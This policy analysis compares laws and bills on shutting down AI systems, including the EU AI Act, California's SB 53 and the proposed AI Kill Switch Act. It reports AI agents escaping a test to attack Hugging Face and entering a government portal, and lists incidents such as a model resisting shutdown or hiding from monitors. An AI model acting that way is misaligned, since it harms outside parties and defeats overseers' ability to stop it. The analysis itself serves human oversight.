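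No article of the Act makes a company responsible for stopping an AI system simply because the system runs on its computers. But a host can acquire duties by taking on another role. For example, if it sells a finished high-risk system in its online shop, it may count as a distributor. A distributor that has reason to think a system breaks the rules must withdraw it or make sure that somebody else does. Offering a bare model through an API probably doesn't create this duty, because the duty applies to systems rather than models.

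Article 25 affects the host indirectly, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the firm may have to disable the scheduler under Article 20, it has a good argument that its agreement with the host should cover stopping inference and identifying accounts.

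Perez found no law that obliges firms sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it, though Article 25 partly fills this gap. But the Act sets no deadline for the host's help, and its list of fines covers providers, distributors and deployers but not suppliers that refuse to sign an agreement. Member states could set their own penalties. Until they do, a small software firm may have little power to change a large cloud company's standard terms.

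If nothing else removes a serious risk from a product, the EU's general product-safety rules allow a regulator to require an internet service to restrict access to the website or app through which people reach the product. This might cut off a public chatbot, but it is poorly suited to stopping an agent that calls a model through a private API.

The Commission already has power over general-purpose models, because the delay applies only to the high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 93, under which it may ask a model's provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum will apply to providers and deployers that break the high-risk rules.

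An Article 93 request goes to the developer, which then has to persuade its hosts, as Anthropic did in June. The article sets no timetable for emergencies, and the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Article 93 is therefore better suited to a model with a lasting fault than to an attack in progress.

### State laws in the United States

California almost enacted a shutdown requirement in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined as stopping the model's training and stopping every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies controlled by others, such as one on somebody else's laptop, so a developer could have completed a "full shutdown" while thousands of copies kept running.

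A separate clause covered companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to find out who the customer was, what it was doing and how it paid. The operator would also have had to log the customer's internet addresses, keep the records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models. This clause put the duty on the company able to carry out the shutdown, which is the bill's best idea. It would not have covered the software firm's account, because serving eighty hospitals takes far less computing power than training a large model.

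Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting.

SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains no shutdown duty. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they respond to serious incidents. A developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

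Two other California laws that took effect in January 2026 don't require an off switch either. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and AB 316 bars a company from using the defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

California has one rule that forces a developer to cut off a customer, but it concerns labelling. The AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which takes effect on 2 August 2026, requires popular image, video and audio generators to include a hidden label in their output showing that AI made it. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed the system's ability to add the label, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. From January 2027, an amendment, AB 853, bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly offering generators that don't add the label. Legislators could treat dangerous models the same way, by giving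 the developer a deadline to revoke the licence and requiring whoever runs the copy to stop using it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require a shutdown capability.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers. It also requires a deployer that lets AI control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to adopt a reasonable risk-management policy based on a recognised standard. An earlier draft would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control. The enacted version leaves shutdown to the deployer's policy. A sensible policy for a power station would include a shutdown mechanism, but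 an operator could argue that the law doesn't require one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law requires developers to keep a working way to intervene in a dangerous model, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 to change this. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules.

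The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, or a product that contains one.
- It offers this technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

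The revenue condition may leave out new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, Anthropic would not have needed an off switch for Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would probably have been covered from the day of the model's release. CISA could settle this, because the bill lets it revise each year which companies and technologies are covered.

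A covered company must be able to do four things:

- stop inference,
- end users' access,
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk, and
- shut the technology down.

Including a "pattern of use" is helpful because a company can block one kind of request without knowing who sent it, as Anthropic eventually did with Fable 5. The last item is vague because the bill doesn't define shutting down or explain how it differs from stopping inference. CISA would have to decide whether shutting down covers queued jobs, stored copies and the programs that run agents. The bill also sets no maximum run-on time.

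CISA must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its functions or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. It must take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The company has 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Such incidents include a model interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it stopped the last version of the research model nine days later. A report on the fifteenth day would have come six days after that, too late to help anyone carry out the shutdown.

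In an emergency, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, so a credible warning is not enough. A model's escape from its operator's control counts as a covered incident even if nobody has been hurt, but a model's ability to help a terrorist doesn't count until the model has done so.

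Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but this condition probably would have prevented the secretary from using the bill to withdraw Fable 5. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model sabotaged a shutdown, hid from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own.

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The secretary must then verify this by audit, inspection or another forensic method. This verification is the bill's greatest advantage over the EU's Act, which doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. But the bill doesn't say how soon the audit must happen, when the order ends or who may approve a restart.

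The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must keep the system off in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and if the secretary doesn't answer, that counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for lacking the required capability and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its model ($500 million ÷ 365), so the higher fine is nearly 15 times what it would gain by leaving the model on. This should make most companies obey an order before appealing it.

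The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The model version that OpenAI overlooked in July might qualify. The exemption is fair to a company that searched properly, but it reduces the incentive to search, since the 30 days begin only when somebody finds the defect.

### Copies run by others

The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of its own covered technology. SB 1047 limited this duty to what the developer controlled. The new bill has no such limit, so it could be read as either including or excluding copies that other people run.

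On the narrow reading, a company needs a shutdown switch only for the copies it operates, so a private installation inside a bank or a ministry could have none. On the broad reading, the company needs a switch for every copy. Anthropic would then have to build remote control into the model it supplies to the Department of War, which said it feared this. CISA could avoid both results by requiring that someone be named to hold the switch for each copy, who might be the customer.

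Copies of open-weight models remain outside the bill's reach. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect these models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the text contains no general exemption for open weights, so the bill could still cover a cloud company's own service if the company earned enough from running an expensive open-weight model.

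### Notice to users the company can't identify

The company must tell "each operator or user" about an emergency order and how it might affect them, but only "to the extent practicable". In the scheduler's case, the developer could notify the host, the host knows the software firm, and the software firm knows the hospitals. The bill doesn't require the host or the software firm to pass the message on, so the developer could comply by notifying only the host, and a ward might not learn of the order until its bookings stopped.

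The bill also does not require anyone to keep usage records before an incident. It preserves only the operating data that exists when the order arrives, and that data can't identify the hospitals if nobody recorded which account belonged to which hospital. A better rule would require each company to pass the notice to its own customers within a fixed time, so that the developer would never have to learn the hospitals' names.

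The list does not include the victims of an attack. Hugging Face would have had no right to a notice about OpenAI's agents unless it was a user of the model. If the bill had covered the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to Washington by 27 August at the latest, because it had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it would not have had to warn Services Australia.

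### Incidents during structured testing

The bill counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted its sponsors to cite the danger of rogue models.

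The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got online, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and another company's servers are not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" and that its agents were still working on the test. Even if the government won, the unreleased model might not be covered, because nobody outside OpenAI could use it.

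The exclusion is reasonably meant to let companies provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every success, but it should end when a test affects anyone outside the laboratory. SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers has narrower wording, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour.

Congress would have to make this change itself. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which incidents are covered, but the bill's text lets the agency revise only the definitions of companies and technologies.

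### Whether a cloud host could be covered

The AI Kill Switch Act could well cover a large cloud host. Amazon, for example, runs other companies' models on Bedrock and sells access to them, so it appears to operate the technology and to offer it to others. Whether it meets the revenue condition depends on how much its customers pay for each model.

The condition uses gross revenue, so a host would count everything its customers pay, including the developer's share. Suppose customers pay a host $700 million a year for a model, and the host passes $450 million to the developer. The host is above the threshold, but the developer is below it unless it has other sales. A developer that sold only through hosts might not count as operating the model. The bill could then cover the host but not the developer, even though its sponsors describe it as a duty on developers.

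That result would still be useful, because if the host is covered, the secretary can send it an order directly and the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone. The host might object that the model isn't "a covered technology of such covered entity", since it belongs to the developer. A court could accept this, so the sponsors should add a sentence that names hosts. A company that only rents out servers would probably remain outside the bill, because its tenant is the one offering the model to others.

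### The other bills and where they stand

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. According to A News, the companies would decide when to use it, so the government could not order a shutdown. The bill would help when the developer sees the danger and wants to act, but not in a case like June's, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

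Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement might extend to software that checks prescriptions. One senator's objection blocks unanimous consent but leaves the bill pending, so The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* overstates the outcome when it describes the bill as officially killed.

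The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns organisations that have agents operating in their networks. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to explain how to list every agent in a network, verify who built it, monitor it and revoke its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). For a private hospital, the standards would be voluntary, and they would help it remove a faulty scheduler from its own systems but give it no control over the underlying model.

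It is unclear when, or even whether, the bill was formally introduced. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Gottheimer and his co-sponsor were introducing it on 3 September, but their announcement gives 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

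A fourth bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fill some of the gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could therefore act before an incident and against a model that the developer had not released. But an attack that stole credentials and test answers might not count as catastrophic.

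The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This would threaten much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

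At the start of December 2026, none of these bills had become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. With so little time left, a vote in the next Congress seems more likely. Democrats will control both chambers then, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. The bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

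### Duties by party

| Status | Party | Duty | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies now | Developer of a general-purpose model (EU) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A request from the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies now | Large developer (California, SB 53) | Report the incident | A critical safety incident | $1 million per violation |
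| Applies now | Developer of a popular image, video or audio generator (California, SB 942) | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Learning that a licensee has disabled the AI label | $5,000 per violation, for each day |
| Applies now | Deployer of AI that controls critical infrastructure (Montana) | Adopt a risk-management policy | Deploying the system | None specified |
| From January 2027 | Large developer (New York, RAISE Act) | Report within 72 hours | A safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million |
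| From December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of a high-risk system (EU) | Build in a stop function and keep logs | Selling the system | 3% or €15 million, as above |
| From December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of a high-risk system (EU) | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Reason to think it breaks the rules | 3% or €15 million, as above |
| From December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer of a high-risk system (EU) | Suspend use and inform the provider and regulator | Reason to think it is dangerous | 3% or €15 million, as above |
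| From December 2027 or August 2028 | Host or other supplier to a high-risk system (EU) | Agree in writing what help it will give | Supplying a component or service | Not on the Act's list of fines |
| Bill | Large developer, and probably a large host (AI Kill Switch Act) | Keep the four capabilities and report incidents within 15 days | Meeting the cost and revenue conditions; for reports, a covered incident | $2 million a day |
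| Bill | The same companies | Obey the order, preserve evidence, notify users and confirm | An emergency order after a covered incident | $20 million a day |
| Bill | Developer (AI Emergency Button Act) | Build in a kill switch | Selling an advanced model in the US | None reported |
| Bill | Federal agencies and contractors (Stop Rogue AI Act) | Be able to find agents and revoke their access | Buying or deploying agents | None reported |
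| Bill | Large developer (FRONTIER Act) | Suspend or restrict a model | An order citing imminent catastrophic risk | Civil or criminal penalties |

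## Deciding who should hold the power to shut down

Lawmakers disagree about who should decide on a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a cabinet secretary order one, Senator Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the companies, and the EU's AI Act relies mainly on the provider and the deployer. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

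In one poll, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Voters this worried may push a government to shut a system down too early, so it matters who else has a say. Who should hold the power also depends on what the switch shuts off. A hospital should clearly be able to stop its own scheduler, but not to withdraw the model behind it from everyone else.

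### The case for each candidate

The developer understands the model best. It has tested the model, can compare complaints from every host, and has the best chance of telling whether a fault lies in the model or in a customer's program. It can also offer a milder remedy than a shutdown, such as the filter Anthropic built for Fable 5. But a developer loses revenue or research time when it stops a model, and on 27 June OpenAI let a suspicious test continue. Some customers also see a developer's switch as a threat, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

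The host controls the machines, so it can stop a model even if the developer refuses, goes bankrupt or has lost control of its own systems. But the host usually knows little about what it is stopping, and it may have interests of its own. Amazon, for example, gave the warning that led to the June shutdown and sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor, but a host with unlimited discretion could use a shutdown to do so.

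The deployer knows what depends on the system. Only the hospital can tell whether its clerks could cope without it tonight. The deployer also usually sees the harm first, and it should never need permission to stop using a product. But it bears the losses from an interruption, while the people in danger may be strangers. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's partner in the test that led to the attack, and no deployer had a reason to protect it. A deployer should therefore have complete control over its own use but no veto over anyone else's decision to stop.

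A government can compel a company that refuses to act, and it is responsible for people who have no contract with any of the companies. It doesn't have to operate the switch itself. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) explains that the House bill separates ordering a shutdown from carrying it out. This division is useful because engineers who know the system perform the shutdown, and someone outside the government sees every order and can challenge it. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the advocacy group ARI endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard.

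Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have some power of this kind. According to Rozenshtein, he wrote days before the June letter arrived that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The June shutdown is the main argument against trusting a government with this power. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and says it was based on contested technical facts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes officials for deciding in an evening on verbal evidence, and calls for a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the order and independent checks. These demands are modest and need not delay an emergency order. An official can write a reason in ten minutes,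 and the appeal and checks can follow while the system is off.

### Abuse, attack, leverage and false safety

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any mandatory switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a government switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises concerns about free speech. According to the magazine, supporters of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly for this reason. His objection is strong against a blanket shutdown of a chatbot that millions of people use to read and write, but much weaker against an order to suspend twenty accounts that are attacking a power grid. The law should therefore make officials who want a blanket shutdown explain why a targeted one wouldn't be enough.

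Hackers could also attack a shutdown switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. It compares them with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Nvidia made a similar argument about switches in its chips. The risk depends on what the law makes companies build. A cloud host can already cancel accounts and stop models, so requiring it to do so on request would give hackers little more to exploit, while a single command that stopped every copy everywhere would give them much more. Keeping the government away from the controls also reduces the risk, because a hacker who broke into its systems could only send a forged order, which the host could check by telephone.

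Foreign customers worry that a shutdown power could be used as leverage against them. An article in Lawfare on Europe's dependence on American technology separates the power to cut off a system or its updates, for example through sanctions, from the power to make an American company hand over data it holds abroad. People often confuse the two. The distinction is useful for designing a shutdown, because an authority that can order a host to block an account doesn't also need to read that account's prompts.

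Mondaq regards heavy reliance on foreign technology as a growing risk for British businesses, after the June order cut off their access without warning. Limits on using a shutdown switch can't fully remove this risk, because a government that wants leverage may ignore them. A backup system that runs outside American control protects a British hospital better.

Thierer's most original objection is that a mandate may create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would do what the law required and then stop, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This is likely if companies only have to certify that they have a switch, but less likely if they must publish how long their last drill took, because customers could then prefer companies that shut down faster. He also points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. This is a good reason not to expect too much of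 the bill but a weaker reason to reject it, since large AI companies already need a way to cut off customers who don't pay.

### One, two or all three

Requiring several parties to agree before a system stops can limit abuse, but it also makes necessary stops less likely. In a hypothetical example, three independent parties can each stop the same system. Each acts 90% of the time when a stop is necessary, and each wrongly decides to stop the system in 1% of years.

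If any one party can stop the system, a necessary stop fails only when all three fail to act, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If all three must agree, the stop succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. If two must agree, it succeeds 97.2% of the time, which is the 72.9% chance that all three act plus the 24.3% chance that exactly two do. The same method gives the rate of wrongful stops, assuming that wrong decisions in the same year coincide.

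| Rule | A necessary stop succeeds | It fails about once in | Years with a wrongful stop | A wrongful stop happens about once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one party can stop it | 99.9% | 1,000 emergencies | 2.97% | 34 years |
| Two of three must agree | 97.2% | 36 emergencies | 0.03% | 3,400 years |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 4 emergencies | 0.0001% | 1 million years |

Requiring two parties to agree cuts wrongful stops by a factor of about 100 and lowers the success rate by less than three percentage points. Requiring the third party to agree as well lowers the success rate by another 24 points, with little further benefit. Suppose a real emergency comes once in ten years. Letting any one party act is the best rule if a missed stop does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Requiring all three to agree is best only if a wrongful stop is more than 80 times as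 bad as a missed one, which is hard to imagine outside systems such as life support.

The number of parties required can also depend on how long the system stays off. If a wrongful stop lasts two weeks unless something ends it sooner, letting any one party act would cause about 10 hours of wrongful downtime in an average year, compared with 6 minutes if two must agree. If any one party can stop the system for four hours but needs a second party's agreement to keep it off for longer, the average is about 13 minutes. The initial stop still succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the parties can use the four hours to examine the evidence. This combination seems better than any of the three simple rules for most systems, as long as the second party checks the evidence instead of deferring to the first.

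These results depend heavily on the parties being independent. If all three use the same software to call their staff, one failure can keep all of them from acting. If this happens in 5% of emergencies, and each party still acts 90% of the time overall, the chance that at least one acts falls from 99.9% to 95%. A rule that lets any one party order the shutdown would then fail 50 times as often.

Shared pressure has a similar effect on wrongful stops. If half of each party's wrongful stops come from something that affects all three, such as a false alert or a call from the same official, then two of the three wrongly agree in about 0.5% of years, or 17 times as often as before. Requiring all three to agree would still allow a wrongful stop in about 0.5% of years, so it is hardly safer than requiring two. If three American companies vote on shutting down a British hospital's system, their votes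 may not be independent, because the US government could pressure all three at once. A host that has invested in the developer isn't fully independent of it either.

The voting rules also apply only to parties that can each stop the same system. The hospital, the software firm and the host can each stop one hospital's scheduler, if the scheduler's program can't switch to another model. The hospital has no switch for the model as a whole, so none of the rules would give it a say over that. A developer that can only ask a host to act doesn't have a second switch, since its request fails whenever the host fails. If a model runs at two hosts, both have to act to withdraw it completely. If each independently does so 90% of the time, the withdrawal succeeds 81% of the time, and no voting rule can raise that figure.

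Joint approval makes more sense for starting an AI system than for stopping one. Slashdot reported in 2024 on a proposal to require several parties to approve risky AI training, much as locks on nuclear weapons prevent one person from launching them. Restarting a faulty model is usually the dangerous step, as launching is for a nuclear weapon, so the parties should make it easy to stop a model and harder to restart it.

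### How automated trading divides the power to stop

Trading firms use algorithms that can send millions of orders in less than an hour, and regulators have already divided the power to stop them among several companies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue, such as a stock exchange. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, or any group of them, at once, though the firm doesn't need a single button to do this.

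Some firms let clients trade through their connection to a venue, much as the software firm lets hospitals reach a model through its account. Such a firm must be able to stop its clients' orders, and it has to run its own checks on them even if the clients run theirs. The venue has a further switch. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), it can suspend a trader on its own initiative or at the request of the member firm, the company that guarantees the firm's trades or the regulator. In some cases the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, can ask too. The venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

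- the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself,
- the orders are mistaken duplicates, or
- the venue or the regulator has suspended the member.

None of these parties needs the others' consent. The firm can cancel its own orders for any reason, while the venue can cancel them only under certain conditions and must publish its policies, including how it resolves disputes. This resembles the rule that any one party can stop a system, except that the party further from the trades has narrower grounds for doing so. The arrangement is a good model for a cloud host, which, like the venue, is powerful but poorly informed.

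The EU's requirements for the switch also cover records. A trading firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. The regulation's preamble explains that a firm can't withdraw the right orders unless it always knows whose they are. If a client passes its access on to others, the firm must be able to tell those users' orders apart, but it doesn't have to know who the users are. The codes for the eighty hospitals would work the same way, and the trading rules suggest that such codes are practical even at very high volumes.

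The United States puts similar duties on brokers. Its 2010 market-access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new code on seven servers but not the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When customers' orders reached that server, the old function sent out new orders continuously because it did not detect that it had already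 filled the original ones.

The system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC puts the loss at over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Its total is somewhat higher than the one O'Brien and colleagues give.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that named the faulty function, but staff didn't generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Technicians tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old function on those servers as well.

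So the party with the best knowledge and full control still failed to stop the system in time. Knight could have disconnected the system from the market, but according to the SEC it had no clear guidance for its technicians on when to do so. Whoever has the power to shut down a system also needs conditions for using that power, agreed in advance. Under the EU's later rules, a firm's system must automatically disable an algorithm that has repeated a trade a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. An operator could limit a scheduling agent in the same way, for example by pausing it after it has moved the same scan three times.

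Knight's case also gives Thierer's warning some support. In its first compliance review, the company mostly listed the controls it already had, checked that they worked, and concluded that it met the rule. It didn't consider what would happen if the software that sent orders malfunctioned. In March 2012, five months before the loss, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. But the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, so the standard was not too low. Knight had mistaken paperwork for compliance, and a realistic drill would have been more likely to expose the gap.

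Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market-access rule (SEC, 2013). Knight's own loss was about 38 times as large, so the company already had a strong financial reason to install a better switch. An AI developer may have less reason, because much of the damage from a runaway agent falls on others. Penalties or compensation therefore have to provide more of the incentive than they do in trading.

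The comparison with trading fails in several ways. Every order has to pass through a venue that can identify the member who sent it, while an AI agent can act through thousands of unrelated websites, and a copy of an open-weight model can run without any host knowing about it. Trading firms also need a licence and have a regulator that can inspect them, which isn't true of most firms that build on an AI model. Cancelling an unexecuted order usually does little harm to anyone else, but stopping an AI scheduler can delay a patient's treatment. The trading rules are therefore a useful guide for models that run in the cloud, where a host can do what the venue does, but they offer little help for models that run on laptops.

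### An allocation for each arrangement

A sensible general rule is that any party with a credible sign of serious harm may immediately stop any part of the system it is able to stop. If other people depend on the system, keeping it off for more than about four hours should require agreement from a second, independent party. A deployer doesn't need agreement to stop only its own use. Developers and hosts may still retire a model in the ordinary way, with notice.

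A government order can replace the second party's agreement, but it should state a reason, name the narrowest shutdown that would work, and expire unless officials renew it. If the parties still disagree after four hours, the system should return to the state they chose beforehand. That state would normally be on for a scheduler, and it would be off for a model that might help attack a power grid.

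| Arrangement | Who may act first | Who should confirm a longer stop | What the contract most needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer; deployer, for its own use | An independent reviewer or regulator, because only the developer can reach the model | Early warning for deployers |
| Developer's model sold through a cloud | Host, for any account or the model; deployer, for its own use | Developer | A deadline for the host to carry out the developer's request |
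| Private or disconnected government installation | The agency or the contractor that runs it | A senior official outside the unit that uses the system | A duty on the developer to report faults it finds in the model |
| Open weights on rented servers | Tenant; host, by shutting down the server | A regulator or court, if the tenant objects | The host's right to suspend a server after a credible report |
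| Model on a device | Owner; maker, if it has a remote connection or licence | The owner's representative, such as a hospital's safety officer | A safe fallback, and access to activation records |
| Access through a reseller | Reseller, for one customer | Developer or host | A code for each customer, and a deadline after which the developer or host may cut off the reseller |

In the cloud arrangement, the host should shut the system down when the developer asks, because the developer is better informed. The host should act on its own judgement only when it can see the danger itself, for example when an attack is coming from its servers. In the government installation, the developer gets no switch, because customers like the Pentagon won't accept one. On devices, the maker should be able to shut down the model but not functions that keep somebody alive.

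The arrangement for open-weight models is the weakest, because the tenant can move the model to another host or to its own computer. Under every arrangement, the owner of a system keeps the right to lock out an agent that attacks it.

### What the contracts should say

Each contract should name an emergency contact with the authority to stop the system, and a deputy. The EU requires trading firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. The hospital, the software firm, the host and the developer could test theirs with an unannounced call every three months.

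The response time should run until the last job has ended, not just until someone answers the phone. For the scheduler, the contract might allow 15 minutes to answer and an hour to stop everything, including queued requests. A host that can't end batch jobs within an hour should have to say so before the firm signs.

In an emergency, the party that holds the records should release what the others need to find the right account or copy. This is normally no more than an abuse notice would contain if it gave an account code and left out any content. EU rules on trading venues are a useful precedent because they require a venue that outsources important functions to set out in writing its access to the supplier's books and records. The contract should also require a log of every emergency request, so an auditor can later check whether anyone used emergencies to spy on a competitor's customers.

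A clause that lets a party stop the system without first asking permission should list the signs that justify doing so, such as an agent attacking an outside system or moving several urgent scans without explanation. It should also require that party to tell the others within, say, 30 minutes. Knight's technicians might have disconnected their system sooner under such a clause.

Compensation is the hardest term to get right. A host that had to pay for all the losses of eighty hospitals after a mistaken stop, but paid nothing when it failed to act, would wait too long, while a host that never paid anything might stop systems carelessly. A reasonable compromise is for a party that acted on a listed sign to pay only a refund, while a fund that all the companies pay into covers the hospitals' extra costs, such as clerks' wages. A party that acted without evidence, or ignored a listed sign, should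 pay the losses itself up to a limit. If a government orders a stop that turns out to be unjustified, it should pay, which would also give officials a reason to choose the narrowest order.

Finally, the contract should require two approvals for a restart, one from the party that stopped the system or found the fault and one from somebody who doesn't lose money while the system is off. For the scheduler, these could be the software firm's engineer and the hospital's patient-safety officer. If they can't agree within a few days, an arbitrator they chose in advance should decide, so neither can keep the system off indefinitely by refusing to answer.

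The EU's requirement for written agreements with suppliers won't help a small software firm get these terms until December 2027 at the earliest, and then only for high-risk systems. In the meantime, eighty hospitals that buy together have more bargaining power than the firm that serves them. They could refuse to buy any scheduler whose vendor can't show a signed promise from its host.
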